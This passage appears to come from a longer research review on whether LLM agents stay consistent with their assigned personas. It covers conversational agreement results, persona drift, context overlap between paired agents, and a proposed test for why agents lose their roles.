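An agent can describe its persona correctly and still not act on it. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) asked simulated Americans what they thought of a topic, such as taxes or Coca-Cola, and how easily others could change their minds. They then paired the agents for a conversation, and a judge model rated from 1 to 5 how much each pair agreed at the end.

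Agents with similar opinions agreed more, as expected, and so did agents that had described themselves as more open. All seven small downloadable models passed these two basic tests. But in the detailed results for Qwen2.5-7B, even agents with opposite opinions averaged about 3.6. Fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3, so agents almost never openly disagreed.

Another inconsistency was that two agents that both strongly disliked something agreed much less than two that both strongly liked it. Openness also stopped predicting agreement when opinions were furthest apart, which is when it should matter most. More open agents agreed more than two stubborn ones in only 6 of 28 combinations.

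Mooney and colleagues estimate that agents with opposite opinions should score about 1.8. The estimate assumes that people disagree as strongly as they agree, which is doubtful because many people soften disagreement out of politeness. The study also had no human conversations for comparison. The researchers analysed only the final scores, so the agents may have argued at first and then given way, or never argued.

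Asking agents about themselves can also miss drift, because an agent can give the right answer about its persona and then act out of character in its next message. Luo and Laban measured drift this way, asking agents about their concerns, feelings and motives during the conversation, and found that their labels made the answers more stable in most cases. The ADHD study avoided the problem by rating the conversation itself.

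### How separate contexts become partly shared

Two agents with separate contexts start with different prompts, but every message they exchange ends up in both contexts. Suppose each agent has a 300-token persona prompt and writes 100 tokens per turn. After eight turns each, both contexts contain the same 1,600 tokens of conversation and differ only in the 300-token prompt, so 84% of each context is shared. Apart from private information and speaker labels, the setup is now close to one model playing both roles.

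The prompt may have more than 16% of the influence, since a model can give some words much more weight than others. But the figure shows why separate contexts protect an agent's role most at the start. If the customer agent later writes one line that sounds like the hotel, that line can help to keep it in the wrong role, as happened with the Aura persona.

Better labels can stop an agent from confusing its own words with its partner's, but the agent still sees what its partner said and who said it. With stricter separation, each agent would receive only the information it needs from its partner, such as a price or a decision, in neutral wording. This might prevent an agent from picking up its partner's style, but it would also remove the tone and hesitation that make a simulated negotiation realistic.

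A good test of why agents lose their role would vary the partner while keeping the length and stage of the conversation fixed. The same customer agent could deal with a hotel agent, a fixed script containing the same offers in neutral language, and a hotel agent that talks like a pirate. The customer is copying its partner if it starts to talk like a pirate, and returning to its default if it becomes a polite receptionist with all three.

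The test would also need a version in which one model call writes both the customer and the hotel. Neither *Echoing* nor *SPASM* included such a version, so their results show that separate agents can lose their roles, but not whether this happens more or less often than with two characters in a single output.
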